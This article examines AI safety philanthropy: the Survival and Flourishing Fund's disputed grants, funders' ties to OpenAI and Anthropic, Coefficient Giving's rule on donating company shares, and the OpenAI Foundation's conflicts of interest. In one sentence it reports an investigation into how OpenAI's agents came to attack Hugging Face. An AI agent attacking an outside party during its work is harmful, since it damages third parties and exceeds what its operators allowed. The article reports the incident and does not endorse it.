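The Survival and Flourishing Fund has found it difficult to add outside checks. Its 2026 round caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and the organisation that runs it declined to process some of the grants they had recommended. It then invited nine organisations, only four of which it named, to give opinions on disputed grants. The panel cannot approve or veto anything. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. It explained the decision publicly, though most rejected applicants get no public explanation.

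Supporters can point out that these funders are small by other standards. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety and security. Companies also have plenty of influence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society did. If private donors withdrew, governments might hear mostly from the companies they were trying to regulate. This is a good argument for keeping the donors, but it doesn't justify secrecy about their grants, and publishing a complete list would take them very little effort.

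### Ties to AI companies

That defence assumes that the donors are independent of the companies, but several have close ties to them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and Muehlhauser was on its board in 2023.

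Funders and companies also recruit from the same group of people. Berger wrote that some candidates for his grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and he thought they might do about as much good there. Someone who hopes to work at a company may hesitate to pay for research that embarrasses it. But some evidence suggests that grantees don't hold back. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving mentioned this with approval when it announced Redwood's new grant.

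On 22 October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a rule about the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies that it and Good Ventures sometimes invest in. According to Manifund, they will now by default give their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that the policies would affect. The malaria charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A funder that has given away its shares can't profit from a law that helps the company, but the rule doesn't remove the influence of friendships, marriages or the hope of a future job.

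Astralis goes further in one respect and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If other funders did the same, they would lose much of the new money they expect, because some of the most likely new donors made their fortunes at Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation couldn't follow such a rule, because much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team. The foundation may choose excellent projects, and its money would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But a researcher who wanted to study whether governments should stop OpenAI from training a larger model would be asking for money from a foundation whose wealth could fall if the study concluded that they should.
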